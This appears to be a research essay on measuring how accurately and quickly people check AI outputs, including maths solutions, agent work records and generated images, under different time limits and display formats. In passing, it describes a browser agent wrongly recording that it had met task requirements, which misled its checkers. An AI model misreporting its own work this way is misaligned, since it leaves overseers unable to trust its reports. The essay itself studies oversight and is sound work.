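Students with highlights took about a quarter less time than students with plain text, but they accepted 45% of wrong answers, compared with 28%. They also accepted right answers more often, by six percentage points. Accuracy varied widely from student to student. If the two groups were about the same size, chance could easily explain the difference on right answers, but the difference on wrong answers is probably real.

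Students in this study did have a time limit of two minutes per question and 20 minutes for all ten. Average times were far below two minutes, so most students probably chose when to stop, but the limit still matters because the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect" whenever a student ran out of time. They reasoned that someone who cannot verify an answer in two minutes has little confidence in it.

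This rule lowers a group's accuracy on right answers and raises it on wrong ones. Students with plain text were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, and the rule would then have exaggerated both differences in the table. If 7% of the plain-text verdicts timed out and none of the highlighted ones did, the rule would account for the whole difference on right answers. But it cannot plausibly explain the difference on wrong answers, because more than a third of the plain-text verdicts on those would have had to time out, which is unlikely given an average of 62 seconds.

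Some of the wrong answers that students accepted suggest how highlights mislead. One question asked how many field goals an American football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted only two and answered two. In another question, Arash has 90 yen towards a festival that costs 420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model highlighted the right facts and worked out the club's share, but did not subtract it from what he still needed. A student who followed the highlights would have found a source for every number in the answer without noticing the missing step.

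Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so an even mix of right and wrong answers is unrealistic. They combined their results with models' accuracy on 17 sets of questions and estimated that highlights would raise people's overall accuracy by about three points. By their figures, highlights help if the model is right more than about 75% of the time and hurt otherwise. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here too, because if a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every answer will score 90%, compared with about 82% for a checker with highlights and 78% for one without.

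Colour seems to have helped students catch errors in one study and made them miss errors in the other. One likely reason is that in the highlighting study, the model that wrote the answer also chose which facts to colour, so if it missed a key fact, the checker was likely to miss it too. Zhou and colleagues instead gave every quantity a colour wherever it appeared, in solutions with planted errors. Their students also had to name a faulty step, and after finding several mistakes they had good reason to expect more.

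### Checking the record of an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps and leaves a record of its actions and reasoning, often with screenshots, which gives people far more to check than a maths solution does. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how people check such records, using Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. One task was to find out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. In the first study, ten of the twelve completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only half of the people affected noticed.

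In the final study, twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged eight finished tasks, four with the original display and four with a new one. Half the results were wrong. The new display added a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from both to the relevant parts of the record. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. They had a soft deadline of five minutes, after which a timer turned red and the experimenter gently reminded anyone who had not noticed.

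| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong result, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People gave 37 right verdicts out of 48 with the new display, instead of 35. The researchers' averages for each kind of verdict imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with either display, a false acceptance rate of 46%. The two extra right verdicts came from correct results, which nobody rejected with the new display.

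People who caught an error did so 41 seconds sooner on average with the new display. This compares just 13 verdicts with 13 others, and the uncertainty range includes no difference. People who missed errors were more confident with the new display. Its checklist followed the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

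Other new displays have made people both faster and more accurate. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done. They took 90 seconds per question with the new display, compared with 145 with an existing one, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about the records of coding agents. A new display that marked failed actions in red cut their average time from 99.7 to 44.0 seconds and raised their accuracy from 76% to 95%.

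These people were looking things up, not deciding whether to accept the agent's work. Someone asked where an agent failed already knows that it did, but the person checking the aquarium prices had to suspect a problem before looking for one. A record that is quick to search doesn't help much if nothing prompts the checker to search it.

### Why chosen times do not form a time–accuracy curve

In these studies, fast and slow answers often came from different people judging different items, and those people stopped for different reasons. A format's average time and accuracy therefore don't necessarily give a point on a time–accuracy curve.

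A person may answer quickly because the check was easy or because she gave up too soon. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports many cases of stopping too soon. Thirty-six people with Python experience used a coding agent that sometimes wrote programs with a hidden defect. The programs passed the tests supplied with the task, and participants decided when they were finished. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at four or five out of five.

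Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. It would be easy to conclude that five more minutes of checking would have saved the rest. But the longer time also includes repairing the program, which only someone who has found a defect needs to do. Finding the defect may have made people take longer, as well as the other way round. (Participants who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which suggests that they did more reading and thinking, so repair is unlikely to be the whole explanation.)

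Difficulty can produce the opposite pattern, where slow answers are less accurate even though time helps. In this invented example, checkers usually stop after 30 seconds on easy solutions and after 90 seconds on hard ones:

| | Accuracy if they stop after 30 seconds | Accuracy if they stop after 90 seconds | When they usually stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy solutions | 95% | 97% | 30 seconds |
| Hard solutions | 55% | 70% | 90 seconds |

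Another minute of checking improves accuracy on both kinds of solution. But the experimenter records 95% accuracy for answers given after 30 seconds and 70% for those given after 90 seconds. From those two points alone, thinking longer would appear to make people less accurate.

Differences between people can distort the results further. If careful checkers are both slow and good at maths, their skill will make time look more useful than it is. The verdict also affects how long checking takes. A checker can reject a maths solution as soon as she sees a mistake, but has to read to the end before she can responsibly accept it. With the agent records, rejection took longer. Using the original display, people took an average of 271 seconds to catch a wrong result and 208 seconds to accept a correct one, perhaps because they had to search for proof before rejecting anything.

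Researchers who clean their data still have to assume what the times mean. Zhou and colleagues removed students who were very fast or very slow on average. Nguyen and colleagues removed answers given in under five seconds, after noticing that some students clicked at random near the end to finish quickly. Both rules are sensible, but neither can separate every careless answer from a quick, competent one.

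Comparing average times for whole formats avoids some of these problems, as long as researchers assign people and items to formats at random. If people are faster and more accurate with one format, it is better at the pace they choose. The result is harder to interpret if they are faster but less accurate. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, students with highlights would score about 70% after an average of 47 seconds, and students with plain text about 76% after 62 seconds. Highlights may have made wrong answers more convincing however long students looked at them. Or they may have only encouraged students to stop sooner, without changing their ability, in which case both results could lie on the same curve of accuracy against time.

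An early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's record, and people were most accurate with the slowest one. With a list of requirements and assumptions, they were right 77% of the time and took 525 seconds on average, compared with 57% and 391 seconds with a flowchart. The list may have helped people understand the record, or they may have done better because it lacked context and they went back to the full record, which they consulted twice as often as with the flowchart. Each summary was also tested on a different set of tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

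### What a deadline would have added and spoiled

In the comparison of four maths formats, the researchers could have given a random half of the students a 30-second limit to see how much of the graph's advantage came from being quick to read. If reading speed mattered, the graph's lead over plain steps should have grown under the limit. A limit could not have shown whether students with plain steps would eventually catch up, because they had already chosen to stop after about a minute. To test that, the researchers would have had to make students keep looking for a minimum time before answering.

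A 30-second limit would also have distorted some of the study's measurements. Students who reveal a solution one step at a time might not reach the last step, so their results would have reflected the time spent clicking as well as the format. They would also have had less time to name the faulty step. Without that measure, it would be hard to tell whether students were checking carefully or just calling every solution wrong, since nine in ten solutions are wrong.

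The most useful addition to the highlighting study would have been a group of students given plain text and a 47-second limit. If they had accepted about 45% of the wrong answers, as the students with highlights did, a lack of time could explain the harm. If they had still accepted only about 28%, the highlights must have been misleading. The match would be imperfect because 47 seconds was an average, and some students with highlights took much longer. However, if every student had faced a limit that short, the researchers might never have discovered that highlights lead people to stop early, which matters in practice because nobody makes the delivery manager use all the time she has.

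The new display for agent records made no difference to accuracy when people had enough time, but it might have helped under a strict deadline. People took an average of 271 seconds to catch an error with the original display and 230 with the new one. If that difference is real, a firm four-minute limit would have cut off more of the successful searches with the original display, and the new one would have led to fewer false acceptances.

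The same time limit could have hidden the overconfidence, though, because people who run out of time know they haven't finished and would probably report less confidence with either display. In the actual study, people mostly stopped when they felt they had seen enough, and those who missed an error with the new display were more confident than those who missed one with the original.

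## Measuring accuracy at several time limits

When one group is faster but less accurate than another, average times and accuracies alone can't show whether it is worse at the task or just stops sooner. The psychologist Wayne Wickelgren made this case in 1977. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes the usual remedy, in which the experimenter sets the time at which people must answer, varies it, and measures how accuracy grows.

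### Answering at a signal

In the strictest experiments of this kind, people must answer exactly when a signal sounds. A deadline is looser because people can answer long before it, as many checkers did in the debate pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

Johns, Matsuki and Van Dyke (2015), in *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism*, used signals to study how people connect a verb with its subject when other words come between them. They adapted a 2003 reading experiment by Brian McElree and colleagues, but played the sentences aloud. Five Yale undergraduates each heard 384 sentences. One of the shortest sensible sentences, for example, was about a book ripping, and longer versions put four or eight words about an editor between the subject and the verb. Other sentences made no sense, such as one in which the book laughed. Fifteen tones sounded 350 milliseconds apart, starting just before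 the last word. At each tone, the students pressed one of two keys to show whether they found the sentence acceptable, or both keys if they had not yet decided. They could change their answer at later tones.

Johns and colleagues scored the answers with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone tells two things apart, separately from how readily they say yes. It equals z(share of good items accepted) − z(share of bad items accepted), where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives 0. Of the two invented checkers from earlier, one accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, while the more suspicious one accepts 60% and 10%. Both have a d′ of 1.53, so they are equally good at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

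The researchers then fitted a curve that stays at zero for a short delay, rises steeply, and levels off at a ceiling. They repeated the experiment with 22 young people from the local community, whose reading skills varied widely.

| | Subject next to verb | Four words between | Eight words between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: ceiling (d′) | 3.90 | 2.69 | 1.49 |
| Students: delay before the rise | 0.83 seconds | 1.22 seconds | 1.22 seconds |
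| Community group: ceiling (d′) | 2.69 | 1.48 | 0.83 |
| Community group: delay before the rise | 1.27 seconds | 1.58 seconds | 1.58 seconds |

If the students' mistakes were evenly split between good and bad sentences, their ceilings correspond to about 97%, 91% and 77% correct. Going from four words to eight lowered the ceiling but didn't slow people down any further. According to the fitted curves, an experimenter who tested students only at one second would have found them guessing on both longer sentences and missed a large difference between the two sentence lengths.

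Within the community group, people with larger vocabularies reached higher ceilings, but Johns and colleagues found no sign that they reached them faster. With only 22 people, they could easily have missed a modest difference, and the group started about 0.4 seconds later than the students. Heitz describes an experiment of his own with the opposite result. People with high or low working memory capacity had to name the middle letter in a row of distracting ones, under six deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the difficult rows, both groups began at chance and reached about the same ceiling, but the low-capacity group took longer to reach it. A poor score at a middling deadline can therefore come from slow improvement or a low ceiling, and more time helps only if the cause is slow improvement.

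### A curve for checking AI outputs

Suppose a checker has to accept or reject each output, and half of the outputs are correct. For times t longer than a starting delay d, an experimenter can describe her accuracy with the same kind of curve:

accuracy = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − e^(−(t − d)/τ))

Before d seconds, she has not read enough to do better than chance, so her accuracy is 50%. A is her ceiling accuracy, which she approaches as she gets more time. The time constant τ measures how slowly she approaches it. Her accuracy has risen 63% of the way from 50% to A after d + τ seconds, and 95% of the way after d + 3τ seconds.

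Two invented formats present the same solutions. The terse one has a ceiling of 0.75, a delay of 5 seconds and a time constant of 15 seconds. The detailed one has a ceiling of 0.90, a delay of 15 seconds and a time constant of 50 seconds. The last column shows how many judgments per format an experimenter would need to detect the difference reliably.

| Time allowed | Terse format | Detailed format | Judgments needed per format |
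|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 62% | 50% | about 260 |
| 30 seconds | 70% | 60% | about 360 |
| 45 seconds | 73% | 68% | about 1,200 |
| 60 seconds | 74% | 74% | more than 75,000 |
| 120 seconds | 75% | 85% | about 240 |
| 240 seconds | 75% | 90% | about 100 |

The ranking of the terse and detailed formats reverses near 62 seconds. A researcher who measured accuracy correctly, but at only one time limit, would recommend the terse format at 45 seconds, report no difference at 60, and recommend the detailed format at 120.

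A ceiling below 100% means that the checker still makes some mistakes however long she looks. *Counting the Bandages* models checking as a search in which the chance of having found an error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Suppose a checker accepts everything until she finds an error, and never sees one that isn't there. On an even mix of right and wrong outputs, her accuracy is then 0.5 + 0.5(1 − e^(−V/κ)), which is the curve above with no delay and a ceiling of 100%. In this model, the ceiling is lower only if there are some errors that she wouldn't recognise even if she read the faulty line ten times, so the remaining mistakes might come from errors of this kind.

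Under those assumptions, checkers in the invented example would eventually catch half of the errors in the terse format and 80% in the detailed one. After 45 seconds, they would accept 53% of wrong solutions in the terse format and 64% in the detailed one. After 120 seconds, the figures would be 50% and 30%. Real checkers also reject correct solutions, so an experimenter should plot both accuracy and the false acceptance rate against time.

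Whether people's checking follows such a curve is unknown. In *Counting the Bandages*, Solomon Lijo tested the search formula on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model reviewed short financial briefs, each with one planted wrong figure, and could look up a fixed number of lines in the companies' statements. With 0, 1, 3 and 9 lookups, it caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the errors. An exponential curve fitted somewhat better than a straight line. But the fitted curve, with an average of 3.1 lookups to find an error, predicts about 62% at three lookups, well above the 48% observed. With only 25 briefs at each level, chance could explain that gap.

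Nine lookups also covered every line, so the search had no lines left to check. A person can read every line of a proof and still miss the flaw. The experiment counted lookups rather than seconds, and Lijo notes that it provides no direct evidence about people.

### What several limits cost

The last column of the table comes from a standard formula for comparing two percentages. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of judgments needed per format is

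n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. An experiment of this size would detect a real difference as large as p₁ − p₂ four times out of five, and would report a difference where none exists one time in twenty. At 45 seconds the accuracies are 73.3% and 68.0%, which gives about 1,200 judgments. At 120 seconds they are 75.0% and 85.1%, which gives about 240. The gap is nearly twice as wide at 120 seconds, and because the formula squares it, the experiment can be about a fifth of the size.

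Spreading the same number of judgments over several time limits weakens each comparison. With 240 judgments per format, all at 120 seconds, the experimenter has an 80% chance of detecting the detailed format's lead. If she spreads them evenly over five limits, she has 48 at each, and her chance of detecting the lead at 120 seconds drops to about 24%. To restore it to 80%, she would need 1,200 judgments per format in total.

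Fitting a curve recovers some of this loss, because the judgments at each limit help estimate the same three numbers. Suppose she spreads 1,200 judgments per format evenly over limits of 15, 30, 60, 120 and 240 seconds. If the curves have the assumed shape, she could estimate the 15-point difference between the ceilings with a standard error of about three points. Putting all 1,200 judgments at 240 seconds would halve that error, but she would learn nothing about speed.

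Testing at two time limits can be a good compromise. With about 240 judgments per format at 45 seconds and another 240 at 120 seconds, she would have an 80% chance of showing that the accuracy gap between the formats changes with time. That total of 480 per format is less than half what she would need to confirm the terse format's small lead at 45 seconds. She still couldn't tell where the accuracy curves cross or how high they go, but she would know not to trust a ranking from a single time limit.

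All these figures assume independent judgments. If one person makes many judgments, that person's habits affect them all. The usual correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. With 20 judgments each and a correlation of only 0.05, the experimenter needs almost twice as many judgments. She can avoid much of this increase by having each person judge both formats, with different solutions in each. Judgments of the same solution by different people are also correlated, so she needs many solutions too.

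Testing at several time limits distinguishes output formats better than testing at one when the formats may differ both in how quickly people take them in and in how accurate people eventually become. If the formats lead to the same eventual accuracy and differ only in speed, a short limit and a long one are enough to show the faster format's lead disappearing. If only performance at one limit matters, as when reviewers always get five minutes, every judgment should be made at that limit.

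The experimenter could also choose an accuracy and measure how long people need to reach it. In the invented example, checkers reach 70% after 29 seconds with the terse format and 50 seconds with the detailed one. They reach 80% after 84 seconds with the detailed format and never with the terse one. Psychologists can find such times by adjusting the deadline as people work. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty* describes a method that shortened the deadline after a block of 16 answers if at least 15 were correct, and lengthened it otherwise. This works for tasks that take about a second, but a checker who spends two minutes on each solution would need over half an hour to complete a single block.

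### Announced limits, surprise cutoffs and repeated answers

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well people judge the correctness of AI answers at several time limits. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied both the time people had for a task and their access to a language model, but did not ask them to check the model's answers. Even so, one result shows that a comparison can depend on how much time people have. When people had enough time, those with continuous access to the model scored 34.0% on judging how trustworthy sources were, while those without access scored 44.3%. The study found no such harm when time was short, though the paper advises caution because the effects were small.

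*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring a time–accuracy curve for AI outputs. Visitors to a public website tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated images. The main phase collected 539,749 responses from 37,568 people. After the first five images, the website assigned each image a random viewing time and announced any time limit before showing it.

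| Viewing time | 1 second | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on AI images | 72% | 77% | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of AI images that most people took for real | 43% | 30% | 25% | 17% | 17% |

Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds, but then levelled off. If the researchers had tested only a five-second limit, they would have concluded that people recognise both kinds of image equally well.

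Some flaws also took longer to notice than others. After one second, people were right about 55% of images with functional flaws, such as slack guitar strings, compared with 59% for anatomical flaws and 60% for stylistic flaws. With no time limit, accuracy was 18% higher for functional flaws and 11% higher for the other two. If those are percentage points, functional flaws went from the hardest to spot to the easiest, much as the detailed format overtakes the terse one.

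The picture results also show that the formula's starting accuracy of 50% can be too high. One AI image fooled 73% of viewers after one second and only 30% after twenty. Persuasive wrong answers may have a similar effect. Readers in Wen and colleagues' study were right less than half the time after three minutes with arguments from one of the study's trained models. To describe such outputs, an experimenter would have to estimate the starting accuracy too, and perhaps allow accuracy to fall before it rises.

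Announcing the limit lets people plan, as they would with a real deadline. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Without a deadline, they took longer than 1.4 seconds on 38.8% of trials. When they were heavily penalised for exceeding that limit, they rarely did. Their median time fell from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and their accuracy from 86.8% to 77.8%. They sped up throughout, even on trials they would have finished in time anyway. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014) describes a theory in which people should also accept less and less evidence as a deadline approaches, and should start doing so earlier if they are unsure when it will come.

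An experimenter therefore can't work out the effect of a deadline by cutting off the slow answers in an untimed study. Multiplying the share of answers that arrive in time by the average quality of all answers can also mislead, because the late answers may be better than the on-time ones. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, tested this calculation on an AI model that decided whether to accept simulated laboratory samples, where a late answer counted as a rejection. When the model reasoned before answering, the answers that missed a 2.1-second deadline were worth about five times as much as those that met it, so the calculation predicted about twice the value that the model delivered. The same mistake would overstate checkers' performance if they spend longest on the outputs where careful checking helps most.

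With a surprise cutoff, the checker starts every solution in the same way because she doesn't know whether she will have 20 seconds or three minutes. Her results therefore show how far normal checking has got by a given moment. If she knows she has 20 seconds, she may skip to the last line and test whether the answer is plausible, which is a different method from careful reading. Surprise cutoffs are therefore better for studying how understanding builds up, while announced limits are better for predicting performance under a deadline.

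Heitz cites a study that used both methods with the same people and found similar results, with somewhat lower performance when the signal was unexpected. But those decisions took a fraction of a second, which left people little time to change their approach. The difference may be larger when people check a page of mathematics.

Heitz also notes that people who finish before a late signal have to hold back their answer. A checker who is waiting might keep reading or let their attention drift. To avoid this, he describes a variant in which people answer whenever they like unless a signal interrupts them, and many trials have no signal. With checkers, this would record both when they choose to stop and what they know if they are stopped early. The experimenter would have to analyse the interrupted trials with care, because a late signal interrupts only the checks that people have not already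 finished.

Asking a checker for repeated answers requires the fewest readings per solution. A checker might give a provisional verdict at 15, 30, 60, 120 and 240 seconds, so one reading yields a curve of accuracy over time. The five verdicts are not independent, since someone who understands a solution at 60 seconds will usually still understand it at 120. But the experimenter can see how each person's accuracy changes on the same solution, without comparing different people or problems.

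An early verdict may anchor the checker. If she accepts a solution after 15 seconds, she may spend the next four minutes looking for reasons to defend it. The listening experiment is somewhat reassuring, because Johns and colleagues found much the same pattern with fifteen answers per sentence as McElree and colleagues had found with one. However, their listeners could signal that they were undecided, and the whole process lasted only five seconds. For longer checks, the experimenter should offer an "undecided" option and have some people answer only once, at the longest limit. If this group does better than the people who gave provisional verdicts, the early answers reduced accuracy.

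Announcing a randomly chosen time limit for each solution seems the best default for comparing output formats. It avoids anchoring, matches how real deadlines work, and spreads the effects of practice and fatigue evenly over the limits. It requires more solutions than collecting repeated answers does, and the experimenter should record when people answer to see which limits actually cut them short.

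### Limits that are too short or too long

Heitz advises choosing deadlines that cover slightly more than the range of times people take without a limit. Three deadlines are the minimum for describing a curve, and five to eight are not uncommon.

At the shortest time limits, accuracy doesn't differ between formats because nobody has learned anything yet. In the invented example, every judgment of the detailed format at 15 seconds is a random guess. Those judgments help to show when people start to understand the format, but not how well they eventually understand it. A task can also be so hard that accuracy stays near chance even when people choose their own pace. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people took an average of 7.33 seconds per picture and were right 53.76% of the time. Their accuracy was already so close to chance that a shorter limit could hardly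 have made one type of picture look worse than another.

Most adults can probably check a grade-school sum in any readable format if they have ten minutes, so accuracy at that limit would be close to 100% for every format. Shorter limits could still show which format is faster to check, but an experimenter who wants to compare the highest accuracy each format allows needs problems that some checkers will get wrong even with plenty of time.

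If the longest time limit is too short, the results may not show where accuracy levels off. Suppose the experimenter tests the detailed format at 30, 45 and 60 seconds and finds accuracies of 60%, 68% and 74%. The true curve, with a ceiling of 90%, fits these results. But a curve with a ceiling of 80%, a delay of 19 seconds and a time constant of 26 seconds fits almost as well, giving 60%, 69% and 74%. She would need thousands of judgments at each of these limits to tell the two curves apart. A few hundred at 240 seconds would be enough, because the curves are about 10 points apart by then. The longest limit should be one at which few checkers want more time.

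### Scores that merge speed and accuracy

Researchers who can't measure accuracy at several time limits sometimes combine time and accuracy into one number. The oldest such measure is the inverse efficiency score, which divides the average time of correct answers by the share of answers that are correct. Lower scores are better. *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* gives the example of someone who averages 600 milliseconds with 10% errors and so scores 667. The rate correct score instead divides the share of correct answers by the average time of all answers, which gives the number of correct answers per unit of time.

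Both scores reward guessing. A checker who tosses a coin and answers after five seconds has an inverse efficiency score of 10 seconds. One who takes 45 seconds and is right 75% of the time scores 60 seconds, which is six times worse by this measure. The problem is usually milder in experiments. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, students gave 0.88 correct verdicts per minute with highlights and 0.73 without. Highlights therefore improved the rate of correct verdicts by a fifth, although students who saw them accepted 45% of wrong answers, compared with 28% for students who didn't.

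Response time tends to dominate scores that combine it with accuracy, because it varies more. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* examined experiments in which people judged quantities, and found that the inverse efficiency score mostly reflected their speed.

Newer scores weight speed and accuracy more evenly. The linear integrated speed–accuracy score rescales the share of errors so that it varies about as much as time does, then adds it to the average time. The balanced integration score measures accuracy and time in standard deviations and subtracts time from accuracy. Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022) report in *Same same but different* that the balanced score corrects for differences in how groups trade speed against accuracy, while the linear score did not in their earlier simulations. The balanced score is therefore the better of the two for comparing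 groups of checkers.

The score still can't show whether a curve is rising or has levelled off. Equal weighting is also a value judgement, and a strange one for checking, because it treats a standard deviation of time as worth the same as a standard deviation of accuracy, whether a missed error means a typo or two stranded delivery vans. Because the score depends on the average and spread of everyone's results in the experiment, adding one very slow format can change how the others compare.

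*Counting the Bandages* keeps time and errors separate and finds the point at which a decision would change by dividing the time saved per task by the extra errors let through per task. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, where half the answers were wrong, highlights saved 15 seconds per answer but let through almost 9 extra wrong answers per 100. On these figures, highlights are worth having only if fixing an accepted mistake takes less than about three minutes. This ignores the correct answers that students wrongly rejected, which were slightly less common with highlights. Someone checking homework might accept that limit, but the delivery manager would probably spend three minutes just phoning the first driver.

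## Whether hurried checkers make the same mistakes as less able ones

A time–accuracy curve shows how many mistakes people make at each time limit, but not which ones. Two groups can accept the same number of wrong answers but mostly different ones. For a deadline to stand in for low ability, hurried people and less able people should accept roughly the same wrong answers, or at least benefit from the same changes in output format.

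### Matching two groups on accuracy

An experimenter can test this by giving the same solutions to skilled people with a deadline and less skilled people without one. She adjusts the deadline in a pilot until both groups are equally accurate, then compares their verdicts solution by solution.

Suppose the set includes 100 wrong solutions to maths problems. Fifty use the right method but have an arithmetic slip deep in the text, such as 7 × 8 = 54 on the nineteenth line. The other fifty have a wrong modelling step, which means that the sums are right but the problem is set up wrongly. One of them treats two successive price cuts of 20% as a single cut of 40%. These results are invented:

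| | Hurried skilled group | Unhurried less skilled group |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slips caught, out of 50 | 25 | 45 |
| Wrong modelling steps caught, out of 50 | 45 | 25 |
| Total caught, out of 100 | 70 | 70 |

Both groups have a false acceptance rate of 30%, but they made different mistakes. The hurried people mostly missed slips that they never reached, while the less skilled people read every line but didn't know that the price cuts were wrong. The equal rates therefore don't show that the deadline imitated low ability.

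The difference matters when the experimenter changes the format. Suppose shorter solutions let the hurried group catch 40 of the slips. The less skilled group already had time to read the long versions, so its total stays at 70. Suppose instead that she keeps the long versions and adds a paragraph explaining each modelling step. The less skilled group then catches 40 of the modelling errors, but the hurried group, with more to read, catches five fewer slips.

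| Wrong solutions caught, out of 100 | Hurried skilled group | Unhurried less skilled group |
|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 70 | 70 |
| Shorter text | 85 | 70 |
| Modelling step explained | 65 | 85 |

A developer who tested only hurried people would therefore pick the shorter text, when the explanations are what less able judges need.

One way to compare the groups is to count the mistakes they share. If the two groups' mistakes had nothing to do with each other, they would both accept about 9 of the 100 wrong solutions (30% of 30%). In the example they share only about 5, because each group is good at what the other misses. Two groups with the same weakness for arithmetic slips would share about 13. (The 5 and the 13 assume that chance decides which errors of each type a group misses.)

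In a real experiment, several people would judge each solution, and the experimenter would correlate the hurried group's catch rates with the less skilled group's across solutions. She would need a second hurried group as a benchmark, since even two groups of the same kind wouldn't agree perfectly. With ten people per solution in the example, two hurried groups would have a correlation of about 0.7, and a hurried group and a less skilled one about −0.7. Real groups would differ less sharply. Without the benchmark, she couldn't tell whether a correlation of 0.5 meant that the groups made different mistakes or that she had too few checkers.

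The set also needs correct solutions, and the groups should match on those too, because a group can catch 70 wrong solutions just by rejecting solutions readily. Checkers should also name the fault they found. A checker who rejects the price-cut solution because she distrusts its tone has reached the right verdict, but explaining the modelling step might not help her.

The earlier experiments don't establish whether hurried checkers make the same mistakes as less able ones. Bowman and colleagues' two groups answered different questions. Kirchner and colleagues' small verifiers and hurried people agreed in their trends, not in their individual verdicts.

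Even if hurried people and less able people make different mistakes, a deadline can still be useful if both groups rank formats in the same order, because a developer can then choose a format by testing hurried people. To compare the rankings, the experimenter should include at least two formats, preferably one that reduces reading and one that explains more.

### Knowledge gaps and extra time

The clearest difference between lacking time and lacking skill is how much extra time helps. *GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023) is a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard for anyone outside the field. Skilled people from other fields, who could search the web freely, still did poorly after spending an average of over half an hour per question, more than three times the longest limit in the checking experiments described so far. A specialist with 45 seconds might do just as badly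 on the same questions, but she would improve a great deal with another half-hour.

The second experiment in *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, is a more recent case. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question they guessed, read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, researched it online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final verdict. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%.

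After their research, people were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also had a checklist written by the model. They would have done slightly better by accepting every answer unread. The 20 minutes were a target, and people could stop earlier if they reached a definite conclusion. In a second wave of the experiment, they could also take longer and earned $15 for most of the questions they got right, but few used more time. So the deadline can't explain much of the result.

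Many of them probably made the same mistakes, because they were following the same model. Among people without the list, scores had a standard deviation of only four percentage points. If each person had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would have spread the scores by about six points. (Differences in difficulty between questions would also narrow the spread, so this is only a hint.)

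Doing research also made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. A wrong legal answer may cite a real statute and define its terms correctly, and someone who doesn't know the law can spend 20 minutes confirming those parts.

But time and a search engine can make up for some missing knowledge. Ten more people did the same task without the model's answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. People had scored near chance on similar questions when they had neither the web nor a model. The average is uncertain with only ten people, but it shows that someone who lacks knowledge at the start of a check may have gained it by the end. An experimenter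 who wants less able judges therefore has to decide what they may look up as well as how long they get.

### Skill and time in chess

Chess lets researchers study skill and time pressure on the same decisions. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. A move counted as a blunder if it gave up a guaranteed win or draw. They collected 24.6 million decisions in these positions by amateurs on an internet chess server. To study time pressure, they used games in which each player had three minutes for all their moves.

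They measured a position's difficulty mainly by the share of legal moves that were blunders. Then they tried to predict blunders in a set where half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Information used | Accuracy, all common positions | Accuracy, same position |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the position | 75% | – |
| Players' ratings | 55% | 62% |
| Time left | 53% | 54% |
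| Ratings and time left | – | 63% |

Across all the common positions, the difficulty of the position predicted blunders far better than the player's rating or the time left, and adding rating and time to difficulty did not improve the predictions. A weak player with five to eight seconds left blundered less often in a position where 40% of moves were blunders than a strong player with about 50 seconds left did in a position where 80% were.

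This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use deadlines, because if some positions are hard for everyone, hurried strong players and unhurried weak ones will blunder in many of the same places. But almost any two groups of people would share those mistakes, so the overlap doesn't show that hurry and low skill cause the same additional mistakes. The comparison with a second hurried group is meant to test whether they do.

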